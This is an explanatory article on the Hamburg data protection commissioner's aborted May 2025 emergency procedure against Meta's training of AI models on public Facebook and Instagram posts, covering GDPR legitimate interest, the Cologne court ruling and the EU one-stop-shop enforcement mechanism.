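# The Hamburg data protection commissioner's dropped urgency procedure against Meta's AI training, May 2025

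## Meta's training plan and its supervision from Ireland

In May 2025 Thomas Fuchs, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg, sent Meta a letter as a step toward an emergency order. The order would have barred the company for up to three months from training artificial intelligence on older public Facebook and Instagram posts by people in Germany. He dropped the procedure on 27 May, the day the training began.

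German officials call such a letter a hearing letter because it invites a company to comment before an authority acts. Brandstätter (2025), in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*, reported on 22 May that the Hamburg office had confirmed sending it. On 27 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*, Fuchs decided in agreement with the other German authorities not to proceed. He had needed an emergency power because the authority in Dublin ordinarily has power over Meta.

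### What Meta wanted to use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal bases. The best known is consent, but Meta chose "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent if three conditions are met. Meta would therefore include users' public posts in the training data unless the users objected.

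Meta had announced that it would use all public information on users' profiles, however old, including posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the Hamburg commissioner's office (HmbBfDI). The office's annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), adds profile pictures, reviews and activity in public groups. A post is public if its author has not restricted who can see it, so someone who opened an account in 2009 and never changed the settings could have about sixteen years of material included.

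Meta also planned to train on people's conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot it had launched in the EU in March 2025 inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users could not object to this use and could avoid it only by not talking to the chatbot.

Meta excluded private posts from the training data, along with public content from the accounts of people under 18. The second exclusion depended on whose account it was, so it did not cover a public photograph of a child on a parent's account. Meta's announcement of 14 April 2025, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), also ruled out private messages with friends and family. In March 2026, Meta amended that sentence to add an exception for messages that someone in the chat chooses to share with its AI features.

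Meta wanted the data for its chatbot and for Llama, its family of large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Meta releases Llama openly, so the models also run outside its networks. The company said it wanted European posts because a model trained without them would miss dialects, local knowledge and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm.

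Much of the later dispute depended on how difficult it is to remove posts from a model after training. During training, software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's billions of numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a text. The influence of any one post is spread across those parameters as tiny changes. *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), written by a Meta privacy director, offered the reassurance that a model is "not a database of each person's information". This also means that the model has no entry for a person that Meta could delete. The Hamburg office told users that, with current technology, nobody can remove the influence of training data from a model. An objection made after training has started keeps a person's posts out of later rounds but does not affect earlier ones. Meta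 could in principle train a new model from scratch without the posts, but it could not recall copies of an open model that others had already downloaded. The date on which training began therefore mattered a great deal, both to users and to any authority that had doubts.

### Why Dublin leads and Hamburg speaks for Germany

The GDPR applies in every EU country, and each country has at least one authority to enforce it. To spare companies about thirty parallel investigations, the regulation's "one-stop shop" gives the lead on cross-border processing to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. According to Cunnane and Schultze-Melling's *A Basic Guide to European Data Protection*, Facebook set up in Dublin in 2010 and keeps its privacy compliance function there, so Meta's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The Hamburg office (HmbBfDI)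 explained in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) that the DPC can suspend or completely prohibit Meta's processing for the whole EU and the European Economic Area, which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

The other national authorities take complaints from their own residents and can ask the lead authority for information and help under Article 61. Their strongest ordinary right is to object to the lead authority's draft decision, which it must show them under Article 60. They have four weeks to do so. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, and the board's ruling binds the lead authority. Disputes over the DPC's draft decisions have gone to the board more than once. This process requires a draft decision, however, and a lead authority that works by correspondence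 and recommendation may never produce one. Outside this process, another authority can act alone only in urgent cases, on its own territory and for a limited time, under Article 66.

Hamburg had been dissatisfied with Ireland's supervision before. When WhatsApp announced in January 2021 that it would share more user data with Facebook, the DPC accepted the company's promise that EU users would not be affected. Fortune's *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook* (2021) reported that the Hamburg authority moved against the change anyway, as other European regulators grew impatient with Ireland.

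Hamburg's commissioner is the German authority involved because the states, rather than the federal commissioner, supervise most private companies in Germany, and Meta's German subsidiary has its seat in Hamburg. On its own, this gives the commissioner little power, because Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, in Dublin, is responsible for handling user data. Enforcement Tracker's *Facebook Germany GmbH* records a 2019 case in which the Hamburg office fined the subsidiary €51,000 because nobody had notified the office of the group's data protection officer.

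Hamburg's influence came mainly from representing the other German authorities. According to HmbBfDI's *33. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2025), the office coordinated the German side of the AI training case in 2024 and sent Meta statements on behalf of all the German data protection authorities. LfDI Bremen's *KI-Systeme von Meta*, a notice urging people in Bremen to object, referred readers to Hamburg as the competent authority, and LfD Sachsen-Anhalt (2025) also directed users to Hamburg's advice.

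### The first plan and the pause of 2024

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content from adult users across the EU. The DPC raised several problems with the plan. Meta made some changes, including a four-week notice period, and began notifying users on 22 May. Fratta wrote that by 10 June Meta had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails. Training was to start on 26 June.

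The scope seems to have been unsettled even then. According to a May 2024 press statement that noyb reproduced in its German complaint, Meta assured the DPC that it would use "posts not comments". Fratta's description a few weeks later included public comments.

noyb, the Vienna privacy group led by Max Schrems, filed complaints on 6 June in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It asked the authorities there to use the urgency procedure of Article 66. In announcing the complaints, noyb (2024) argued that Meta needed consent, that "artificial intelligence technology" was far too vague to count as a purpose, and that Meta had by its own account no way to separate sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs, from the rest. Urgency followed from irreversibility: after 26 June there would be nothing left to undo.

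noyb maintained that Meta would also take non-public data, covering everything since 2007 except chats between individuals. This was its interpretation of the new privacy policy, which was worded very broadly, but Meta's public descriptions of the training covered only public content. Based on press reports, noyb also accused the DPC of having struck a "deal" with Meta. Its German complaint treated action by the DPC as unlikely, but within eight days the DPC had asked Meta to wait.

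noyb's criticism of the objection form was better supported. Fratta praised the form as three clicks away and simpler than those of competitors. noyb found that users had to log in to see an otherwise public page and had to give personal reasons. The Hamburg office also recorded that the form asked for a justification. Meta later dropped the requirement to give reasons.

Meta announced the pause on 14 June. It wrote that it was "disappointed" by the request, which the DPC had made on behalf of the European authorities. Without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", it said, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. Schrems credited the complaints filed by his group, noyb. He also pointed out, as The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* reported, that Meta had not changed its privacy policy to make the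 commitment legally binding. The DPC spoke of intensive engagement with the company. It is hard to tell how much the DPC and the complaints each contributed, since the DPC was pressing Meta before noyb filed them and was still in talks with the company when they arrived.

The DPC issued no order. Meta stopped because the DPC asked it to, so there was no prohibition to lift when Meta wanted to start again. The DPC went further in a parallel case that summer. X, formerly Twitter, had begun training its Grok model on European users' data in May without properly informing them, and in early August the DPC took the company to the Irish High Court. X suspended the training.

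### From the pause to the statement of 21 May 2025

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models and personal data, hoping for a consistent reading of the law across Europe. Partly because of this request, Hamburg's Article 61 cooperation procedure with the DPC over Meta was still open at the end of the year. The EDPB adopted its opinion in December. It set out general criteria for authorities to use in such cases but did not rule on Meta's plan. Meta nonetheless wrote in April 2025 that the opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations".

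After the opinion, Meta revised its proposal and sent the DPC new documents. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced in a blog post that training would go ahead and that users would start receiving notifications that week. The post did not give the start date for training, which Meta set for 27 May.

The Hamburg commissioner reacted within a day. The first version of HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), dated 15 April, told users to object before the end of May if they wanted the objection to take full effect. "If so, then now," Fuchs advised. The office explained the details over the following weeks:

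- Users did not have to give reasons, and an objection from 2024 still counted if Meta had confirmed it.
- People with several accounts had to object for each one, unless they had linked them in Meta's Accounts Centre.
- An objection did not cover photos of a person on somebody else's account. There the account holder had to object, or take the picture down.
- People without any Meta account could use a separate form, which asked for more information and supporting documents.

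Authorities in Belgium and the Netherlands issued similar warnings, Kroet noted in *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog*. The Dutch, French and Italian authorities also told the public in April that European authorities were working with the DPC on an assessment, according to *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*. Users who read those notices could reasonably have expected its result before the deadline.

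What came, six days before training was due to begin, was a statement on the DPC's website. In the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) the authority recounted its dealings with Meta since March 2024. It had reviewed the new proposal, collected feedback from the other authorities and made recommendations, and Meta had been "responsive". The DPC then listed what Meta had put in place:

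- updated transparency notices, with specific notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025;
- an objection form that was easier to use;
- a longer notice period, and information on how to switch all published posts from public to private;
- objection forms that worked inside the apps and in every European jurisdiction;
- access to the objection form for more than a year;
- updated protective measures such as de-identification (removing details that point to a person), filtering of the training data, and filters on what the model puts out;
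- updated risk assessments and other GDPR paperwork, including Meta's own assessments of its legitimate interest and of whether training was compatible with the purposes for which it had first collected the data.

Most items on the list concern telling people about the training and letting them opt out. Only the sixth affects the posts of people who do nothing, and none removes older posts from the training data. The claim about a year's access also needs a small qualification, because the form for users' own posts may not have been easy to find throughout. In late June 2024, after the pause, the Hamburg office observed that Meta's privacy policy linked only to the form for data from third-party websites.

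The DPC said it would monitor how Meta rolled out the notices and forms. It also said it had required Meta to compile a report, expected in October 2025, with an updated evaluation of whether the safeguards were effective and appropriate.

The DPC neither prohibited the training nor formally decided that it was lawful. In its statement, it mentioned legitimate interest only when naming the documents Meta had updated, and it said it would continue to assess compliance. The Hamburg office nevertheless treated the statement as a ruling. In its annual report, it wrote that the DPC had surprisingly come to regard legitimate interest as a permissible basis for the training after some minor concessions by Meta. The DPC may have been clearer in its exchanges with other authorities than it was in public.

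The GDPR does not generally require a company to obtain a permit before it processes data, so Meta could start training on 27 May because no authority had prohibited it. Without a draft decision from Dublin, the other authorities had nothing to object to under Article 60 and no dispute to bring before the EDPB by that route. If a German authority wanted to order a halt itself before the training began, it could only use Article 66.

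## The dispute over legitimate interest

An authority or court claimant that wanted to stop the training had to argue that legitimate interest did not cover it. Privacy and consumer groups argued this during May 2025, and a German court rejected the argument on 23 May, four days before the training began. Fuchs gave his opinion in that case and agreed with Meta on more points than his planned emergency order might suggest.

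### The test and the challengers

To rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, a company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB (2024) applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested. The Board also restated that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a company need not try consent first.

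Besides legitimate interest, the board's opinion also covered when a model counts as anonymous and what follows if a company has trained one unlawfully, as HmbBfDI explained in its annual report for 2025. A business that uses another company's model is supposed to check whether an authority or a court has found the training unlawful. A finding against Meta could therefore have affected businesses that build on Llama.

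On 14 May, noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter calling for it to ask users for opt-in consent. noyb pointed out that EU rules on collective redress allowed it to seek injunctions in several countries and to sue for damages afterwards. It calculated that damages of €500 for each of roughly 400 million European users would total about €200 billion, though only if every user claimed and won. Meta told Reuters that noyb was "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Malwarebytes' *Meta sent cease and desist letter over AI training*.

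Two days earlier, the consumer centre for North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) had applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against training on public posts. The application did not cover people's conversations with Meta AI, so the court did not rule on those.

The judges heard both sides and Fuchs on 22 May. *AI hot mess*, a critique by the law professor Pesch, says the hearing lasted six hours. It draws on accounts from two people who attended, one of them from the consumer centre's side. The judges suggested that Meta postpone the training by two or three months, or begin with posts from only one of its networks. Meta refused, and the next day the court dismissed the application.

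Because the consumer centre wanted an interim injunction, the judges carried out only a summary review. Meta had to prove that the training was necessary, but in urgent cases a fact only has to be slightly more likely true than not. The judges also could not refer unclear points of EU law to the EU Court of Justice. Meta's evidence included statements by a product director, which the court treated as sworn, although both of Pesch's sources reported that they lacked the required form. Pesch objects that the judges relied on these statements without looking at them more closely. She accepts that the court could have used informal statements, and she does not suggest that these were false.

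The consumer centre also argued that pooling Facebook and Instagram posts broke the Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without consent. The court held that this ban covers only the deliberate linking of data about the same person, although Pesch's sources had heard the judges say the opposite at the hearing.

### Whether Meta had a legitimate interest

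Under the EDPB's criteria, as summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret*, the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. Commercial interests qualify. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help people plan a holiday, draft texts, and generate pictures and audio, all adapted to regional customs. The Cologne court found this specific enough. Fuchs agreed at the hearing that AI training can be a legitimate interest.

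Schrems argued that the EU Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, so the company could hardly rely on it to take everyone's data for AI. He was referring to the July 2023 ruling in C-252/21. As the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) noted in a letter to Meta, the company lost on that point notably because users could not reasonably expect the advertising use. That reason concerns the balance between Meta's interests and those of its users, so the ruling helps Schrems more on that question than on whether Meta's interest is legitimate in the first place, which it leaves open.

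Pesch points out that the judgment never mentions Llama, a general-purpose model with far more uses than a chat assistant, and she thinks the judges did not know what Meta was training. She probably overstates this, because they recorded Fuchs's remark that Meta was developing stand-alone models open to everyone. However, they described Meta's interest only in terms of the assistant and its features.

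### Whether it needed the posts

Processing is necessary if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. The consumer centre proposed that Meta train on anonymised data, on synthetic data generated by a computer, or only on conversations with its chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to show a need for every item in the data set.

The judges found no sufficiently reliable alternative. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Meta credibly showed that it had examined synthetic data and that this option was not equally suitable. The judges added that, since the EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, courts must not set conditions nobody could meet.

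noyb, which was not a party to the case, had a simpler alternative. If Meta asked for consent and 10% of users agreed, noyb argued, the company would have enough data to learn the EU's languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had no access to social media data and still built better models. Neither claim is secure. noyb gave no evidence for the 10%, and Meta wanted dialects and local knowledge as well as languages. Pesch considers it plausible that most leading models have trained on public posts from LinkedIn and X. But asking would not have been difficult for a company that was already sending notifications to its users about the training.

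Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, also questioned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* whether a company that takes all public content, regardless of relevance or sensitivity, is limiting itself to the data it needs.

Fuchs accepted in principle that the processing was necessary and doubted only the use of especially intrusive items, such as vehicle number plates and credit card numbers. The judges thought de-identification resolved this concern. Meta removes telephone and card numbers, according to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law-firm briefing that welcomes the ruling. Nobody disputed that the data would still not be fully anonymous.

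Pesch suspects that not even Meta knows whether training on the posts will make Llama substantially better. In full proceedings, that uncertainty could count against Meta, which bears the burden of proof.

### The balance and the age of the posts

The third condition depends mainly on how the processing affects people and whether they could reasonably have expected it when the company collected their data.

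The Cologne court considered the training's effects fairly mild. The posts were already public, and Meta and Fuchs confirmed at the hearing that search engines could find them, so the training exposed nothing new. The judges accepted that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, but thought this unlikely for details that appear only once in a huge data set. They did not weigh harm from later use of the AI, such as disinformation, because it was not yet foreseeable enough and people could take separate legal action over it.

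Pesch finds this too confident. Researchers have extracted training data from several models, including versions of Llama, and they do not yet know how well preventive measures work. In 2024, Fuchs's office argued that language models as such are not personal data. According to Pesch's sources, he gave up that view at the hearing.

The judges largely agreed with Hamburg about what users could expect. They held that users could expect the training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first plan, because Meta's general intention was clear by then despite the pause. For older posts, Meta had not substantiated that anyone expected such a use. Most people had long known nothing about AI training. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they might have expected companies to scrape the open web, but they had little reason to expect it on a social network that protects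 its accounts against scraping. Meta also could not rely on what other AI companies were doing, since an industry's possibly abusive habits do not determine what users may expect.

Fuchs had also argued at the hearing that someone who posts on Facebook may expect the company to improve Facebook, but that a stand-alone model anyone can use is fundamentally different. He would have counted expectations from 27 May 2025, when training began, and he confirmed that this also applied to pictures. In its annual report, HmbBfDI described historical data as posts from before the start of training "or at least" from before the first announcement in May 2024.

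Fuchs and the judges agreed that a user posting in 2015 could not have foreseen the AI training. Fuchs concluded that legitimate interest did not cover such posts, but the judges decided that other factors outweighed the lack of foreseeability.

The judges relied mainly on users' ability to refuse. Users had about six weeks to make their old posts private or object. The judges acknowledged that an average user can hardly judge how AI systems work, but thought that anyone in doubt could simply object. They also took into account de-identification and the fact that the posts were already public. They gave Meta's interest extra weight because EU lawmakers had written in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, that Europe should lead in trustworthy AI.

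The weak point in this reasoning is timing. The judges themselves asked what people could expect when Meta collected the data, and a notice in 2025 cannot change what someone expected in 2015. It can only reduce the harm, and only for people who read it and act. The GDPR also gives users a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interest, so Meta was partly getting credit for something the law already required. Meta did go slightly further than required, because Article 21 lets a company ask for reasons related to the user's situation and Meta had stopped asking for them.

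The safeguards came out of Meta's exchanges with the DPC, but the judges also attributed them to the EDPB, which they believed had worked them out over several months with this project in mind. The error matters because the judges saw no reason to depart from the safeguards for users in Germany. They also considered their view consistent with that of the DPC, which had not prohibited the training "so far".

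They were frank about the gaps:

- People who appear in someone else's post depend on the account holder to object.
- Schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages cannot object for their accounts at all. Their public posts may include photographs of children.
- The limits on deleting data from a trained model clearly call a central right of the people concerned into question.

On deletion, Meta promised at the hearing to leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade from the model. The consumer centre did not effectively rebut this. The judges had no comparable remedy for people who appear in other users' posts, but allowed the use because they considered the intrusion slight. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that, under the EDPB's criteria, the intrusiveness of training may depend on whether a company has a direct relationship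 with the people concerned. Meta has no such relationship with people who never opened an account, so the criteria suggest more caution here.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special category data, such as data on health, religion, politics and sexuality, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The Cologne court was certain that Meta's training data would include special category data, because the EU Court of Justice interprets the term to cover even information from which someone could infer a person's state of health.

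In C-252/21 the EU court had also ruled on sensitive and ordinary data that a company collects together and cannot separate. The ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. The Cologne judges quoted this passage. Under a literal reading, Meta would have lost unless an exception covered every sensitive item.

The judges applied the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" to what users post about themselves. C-252/21 requires that the person intended to make the data public and did so by a clear affirmative act. A user who writes about their own illness in a public post probably meets that standard, but it is less clear that a user who never noticed their account was public does. The judges assumed that an average user knows what "public" means.

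The exception cannot cover other people's sensitive data, because nobody can waive this protection on someone else's behalf. Under C-136/17, a 2019 ruling on search engines, a search engine has to respect the ban on processing sensitive data only after the person concerned has asked it to remove a result. The judges applied this to AI training. They held that, as long as Meta was not deliberately seeking sensitive data, the ban needed "activation" by the person concerned, who would have to ask for the data to be removed from the post or the training data.

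This is hard to reconcile with C-252/21, in which the EU court held that the ban applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information. The Cologne judges acknowledged this and said they were limiting Meta's duties rather than the ban itself. Their exception still depends on the company's aim, so in practice that aim becomes decisive again. They distinguished the earlier case because it concerned personalised advertising, but its passage on mixed data is about how a company collects data, whatever the purpose.

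One difficulty with the comparison to search engines is that a search engine can stop showing a link when someone complains, while a request made to Meta after training comes too late to remove much. Meta also chooses what goes into its training data. To make a request, the person has to know that the post exists.

The judges reasoned mainly that any large data set will contain sensitive data, so a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe. EU lawmakers knew this when they passed the AI Act and wrote no special exception for it, so the judges inferred that lawmakers considered such training lawful. Freshfields finds the reasoning compelling. But the judges had said earlier in the ruling that the AI Act leaves the GDPR essentially untouched, and silence in the newer law is weak support for narrowing a ban in the older one. As heise online's *Cologne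 ruling* observed, the judges were not entirely sure of the point, and they left open whether to refer it to the EU Court of Justice in full proceedings.

Fuchs also told the court that informing people and giving them a right to object protects them less effectively when special category data are involved.

### Four examples

Suppose a Facebook user in Germany has a public account and has not objected, and that none of the items below contains sensitive data.

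| Item | noyb | HmbBfDI | Cologne court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her public post from 2015 | Meta needs her opt-in | Legitimate interest does not cover it | Meta may use it, because she could have objected |
| Her public post from September 2024 | Meta needs her opt-in | The answer depends on the cut-off date | Meta may use it, because she could expect the training |
| Her public post from June 2025 | Meta needs her opt-in | Meta may use it in principle | Meta may use it, because she could expect the training |
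| A friend's public photo of a man without an account | Meta needs consent | Legitimate interest does not cover an older photo | Meta may use it, although he cannot object |

The September 2024 post falls between Hamburg's two cutoff dates. Under the date Fuchs preferred at the hearing, the post is historical data and Meta may not use it. Under the fallback date in his office's annual report, Meta may use it because it was posted after the first announcement.

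The photo is a hard case under every view. Fuchs agreed with the court about newer material that people post about themselves, which leaves open whether Meta could use a photo that the friend uploaded in June 2025. If the picture showed the man at a religious service, the Cologne judges would apply the ban on processing sensitive data only once he had asked for the picture to be removed. noyb's opt-in would not fully solve the problem either, because Meta would be asking the friend, who cannot consent for the man.

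## How the urgency procedure works and why Hamburg dropped it

Article 66 lets an authority other than the lead authority act first and justify its action to the other authorities afterwards. To get anything more lasting than a short national order, it has to persuade the EDPB. Hamburg had tried that once, against Facebook in 2021, and failed.

### From a national order to a European one

Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the official text of the GDPR, the procedure has five steps:

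1. An authority concludes that the circumstances are exceptional and that it urgently needs to act to protect people's rights and freedoms. It needs nobody's permission to reach this view.
2. It can then adopt a provisional measure at once, without the draft decision and consultation that Article 60 requires. The measure has legal effect only on the authority's own territory and lasts for a fixed period of at most three months.
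3. Without delay, it tells the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the European Commission what it has ordered and why.
4. If it believes that final measures cannot wait, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. It has to give reasons.
5. The EDPB decides within two weeks, by a simple majority of its members.

A German authority normally sends its hearing letter before the second step, and Fuchs got no further than that.

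The last step is quicker and easier than an ordinary dispute between authorities, in which the board has a month to decide and at first needs a two-thirds majority. In practice, it takes longer than two weeks, because under the EDPB's rules of procedure the period begins only when the board's chair and the authority agree that the file is complete, and the board's secretariat may first have to translate documents into English.

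The board then examines whether the company has infringed the GDPR and whether the matter is too urgent for the ordinary procedure. If it finds both, it can instruct the lead authority to adopt final measures, which may apply across the European Economic Area. If it refuses, the national order expires and the case stays with the lead authority.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2025) will make some of these rules more explicit from 2 April 2027. An authority will have to send its request to the board at least four weeks before its own order expires and include the lead authority's views. If the board refuses the request, the authorities will have to return to the Article 60 procedure. Urgency will be presumed if the lead authority has extended its deadline for a draft decision, another authority has warned it of a need to act, and it still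 misses the extended deadline. This presumption would hardly have helped Hamburg because, as Pesch points out, the DPC's statement indicates a consultation with Meta, not infringement proceedings.

Article 66 also lets any authority go straight to the board, without a national order, if the competent authority has failed to take appropriate action in an urgent case. However, the company can continue the processing while the board considers the request.

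### WhatsApp in 2021 and advertising in 2023

Fuchs's predecessor, Johannes Caspar, opened the WhatsApp procedure in April 2021. He stressed that almost 60 million people in Germany used the service, Fortune reported. On 10 May, according to JD Supra, he provisionally banned Facebook from processing the data of WhatsApp users in Germany for its own purposes, and on 7 June he took the case to the EDPB. WhatsApp kept its new terms of use despite the order. The company said the ban had no legitimate basis and would not affect their rollout, RTÉ reported.

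In July, the EDPB (2021) refused to order final measures. The board thought Facebook was highly likely to be using WhatsApp data already for security and to improve its products. But WhatsApp's information for users was contradictory and ambiguous, and the board could not reconcile it with the companies' written commitments and submissions. It therefore could not establish with certainty what Facebook was doing with the data. It did not know whether Facebook had begun processing the data for marketing.

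Hamburg also failed to establish urgency. The new terms contained much the same problems as the old ones, so the board did not accept that introducing them was enough to make the matter urgent. The law presumes urgency if a lead authority fails to answer a formal request for assistance under Article 61, but Hamburg had not shown that the DPC had failed to answer one. According to the EDPB's minutes, a majority of members supported this outcome. The board still asked the DPC to investigate Facebook's use of WhatsApp data as a priority.

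Two years later, Norway had far more support for its case. In December 2022, following binding decisions by the EDPB, the DPC had found that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online. It gave Meta three months to comply. In April 2023, Meta changed its legal basis for most of this processing to legitimate interest.

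According to the EDPB's later account, the DPC responded to the change by circulating Meta's compliance reports without its own analysis, asking the other authorities for their views, and making clear that it would not submit a new draft decision. Hamburg replied that consent was the only possible legal basis. Norway's authority had expressed serious doubts on the day the reports arrived, but it declined Meta's request for a meeting, citing the DPC's role as lead authority.

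The Norwegians stopped waiting and issued an order on 14 July, according to Clym's *EDPB Publishes Urgent Binding Decision Banning Meta’s Behavioral Advertising Within the EEA*, a summary by a compliance company. The order banned Meta for three months from using the data of people in Norway for behavioural advertising on the basis of contract or legitimate interest. On 26 September the Norwegians asked the EDPB for final measures.

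The board adopted *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023 requested by the Norwegian SA* (2023) on 27 October. The decision gave the DPC two weeks to impose the ban across the whole European Economic Area, and the DPC did so on 10 November, according to EFDPO's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision regarding Meta* (2023), a reprint of the board's press release. Norway's order had become a European ban in less than four months, against the preference of the DPC, the lead authority, which had planned no new decision.

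The two requests took about five weeks and one month respectively, so speed does not explain the different results. Norway cited final decisions against Meta that the company had not obeyed. Hamburg had only a strong suspicion about what Facebook was doing, which the board shared, but the board wanted proof.

### The hearing letter

The Hamburg commissioner addressed the May 2025 letter to Meta Platforms Ireland. Brandstätter reported that the letter concerned only historical data from Germany. Even under an order, Meta could therefore still have trained on newer posts from Germany and on posts of any age from other countries.

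Meta had until the morning of Monday 26 May to respond, which left Hamburg about a day to consider the answer and issue an order before training began. Taylor Wessing reported the same deadline, but wrote that Hamburg wanted to prohibit the training for "at least another three months", although Article 66 allows a maximum of three months.

The letter became public through the Cologne case. According to Pesch's two sources, Fuchs announced at the hearing on 22 May that he would immediately take provisional measures against Meta. The three-page official minutes record only that he made a statement. The same day, the DPC told Brandstätter that, for the time being, it saw no need for an urgent measure.

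The date of the letter is uncertain. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, a commentary written the day after the DPC's statement of 21 May, places the letter after that statement. HmbBfDI implied the opposite order in its annual report. It wrote that when it sent the letter, it and the DPC "initially" seemed to agree that legitimate interest did not cover historical data. By that account, the DPC changed its position later, a few days before training began.

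Fuchs's likely aim depends on whether he wrote before or after the DPC's statement. If he wrote before it, he may have expected the DPC to support him, or at least not to oppose him, and a German order could have served as a stopgap until the DPC acted. If he wrote afterwards, he was challenging a position the lead authority had just published. Hamburg may also have learned of the DPC's new position privately before 21 May, which would make both accounts partly right.

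Some evidence supports Hamburg's version. In their April notices, a month before training began, the Dutch, French and Italian authorities said they were still examining, among other points, whether old data was compatible with its new use. That does not establish that the DPC ever shared Hamburg's answer, and Hamburg itself wrote only that the two "seemed" to agree.

Some accounts overstated the letter's effect. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), published on 23 May, said Hamburg had "issued" an urgency procedure against both Meta and the DPC, which would require the DPC to stop the training. In its annual report, HmbBfDI described the letter as preparation for a "possible" procedure. HmbBfDI issued no order, and an order under Article 66(1) would have bound Meta, not the DPC. Only a binding decision by the EDPB could have forced the DPC to act, as one did in the Norwegian case.

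### Why Fuchs stopped

In its statement of 27 May, Hamburg said it dropped the procedure because of the Cologne ruling and the need for a consistent European approach, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. European authorities assessed the training differently, and Hamburg did not think a procedure for Germany alone could resolve those differences when the EU authorities were planning to evaluate Meta's approach. The office told Euractiv that "an isolated urgency procedure for Germany is not a suitable path", according to Leaders League's *Germany backs down as Meta moves forward with AI training* (2025).

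The Cologne judgment was final, as heise's *Urgent decision* reported, although the parties could still bring full proceedings. The judges had ruled only on the consumer centre's application for an injunction, not on an order by Hamburg, and their summary review did not oblige an independent data protection authority to adopt their view. Still, Meta could have challenged an emergency order in court and cited the recent Cologne judgment, in which a higher regional court had heard and rejected Fuchs's argument about historical data.

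The DPC's position was probably the greater obstacle. Fuchs could issue a three-month order without the DPC, but he would have needed a majority on the EDPB to extend it. The board would have had to find that Meta was infringing the GDPR, even though the DPC, as lead authority, had examined the plan for more than a year and let it proceed. If Hamburg's account is accurate, Fuchs had lost an apparent ally on the central legal question within days.

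HmbBfDI wrote in its annual report that it dropped the procedure after consulting the other German authorities, "above all" to get a uniform assessment at EU level. Agreeing to drop it did not mean that they approved of the training. On 23 May, Alexander Rossnagel, the data protection commissioner of Hesse, had urged users to opt out as soon as possible, and his Brandenburg colleague Dagmar Hartge thought that fan page operators had a particular duty to act. Fuchs also still believed that the training should stop, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*.

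The planned evaluation is the vaguest of Hamburg's reasons. The commentary on the DPC's statement called it "unspecified" and suggested that Hamburg may have wanted to be able to press for a stricter interpretation later. The evaluation was most likely the DPC's review of the report it had required from Meta for October. Pesch's sources also heard at the Cologne hearing that the DPC would open proceedings over possible violations in October at the earliest. Neither the review nor the proceedings gave Hamburg a formal decision by the board or a deadline for one.

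### Three months against a trained model

According to Leaders League, Hamburg also argued that a ban in Germany alone would have little practical effect. The argument is not in Digital Policy Alert's summary or the annual report, and it is only partly convincing. The order would not have protected users in France or Spain, but while it lasted, it would have kept older posts by people in Germany out of the model.

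The outcome after three months would have depended mainly on the EDPB. An order issued on 26 May could have lasted until late August. If Hamburg had asked for a binding decision in early June and the board had worked at the same pace as in 2021 and 2023, it would have decided in July, leaving the DPC time to impose a ban before the German order expired.

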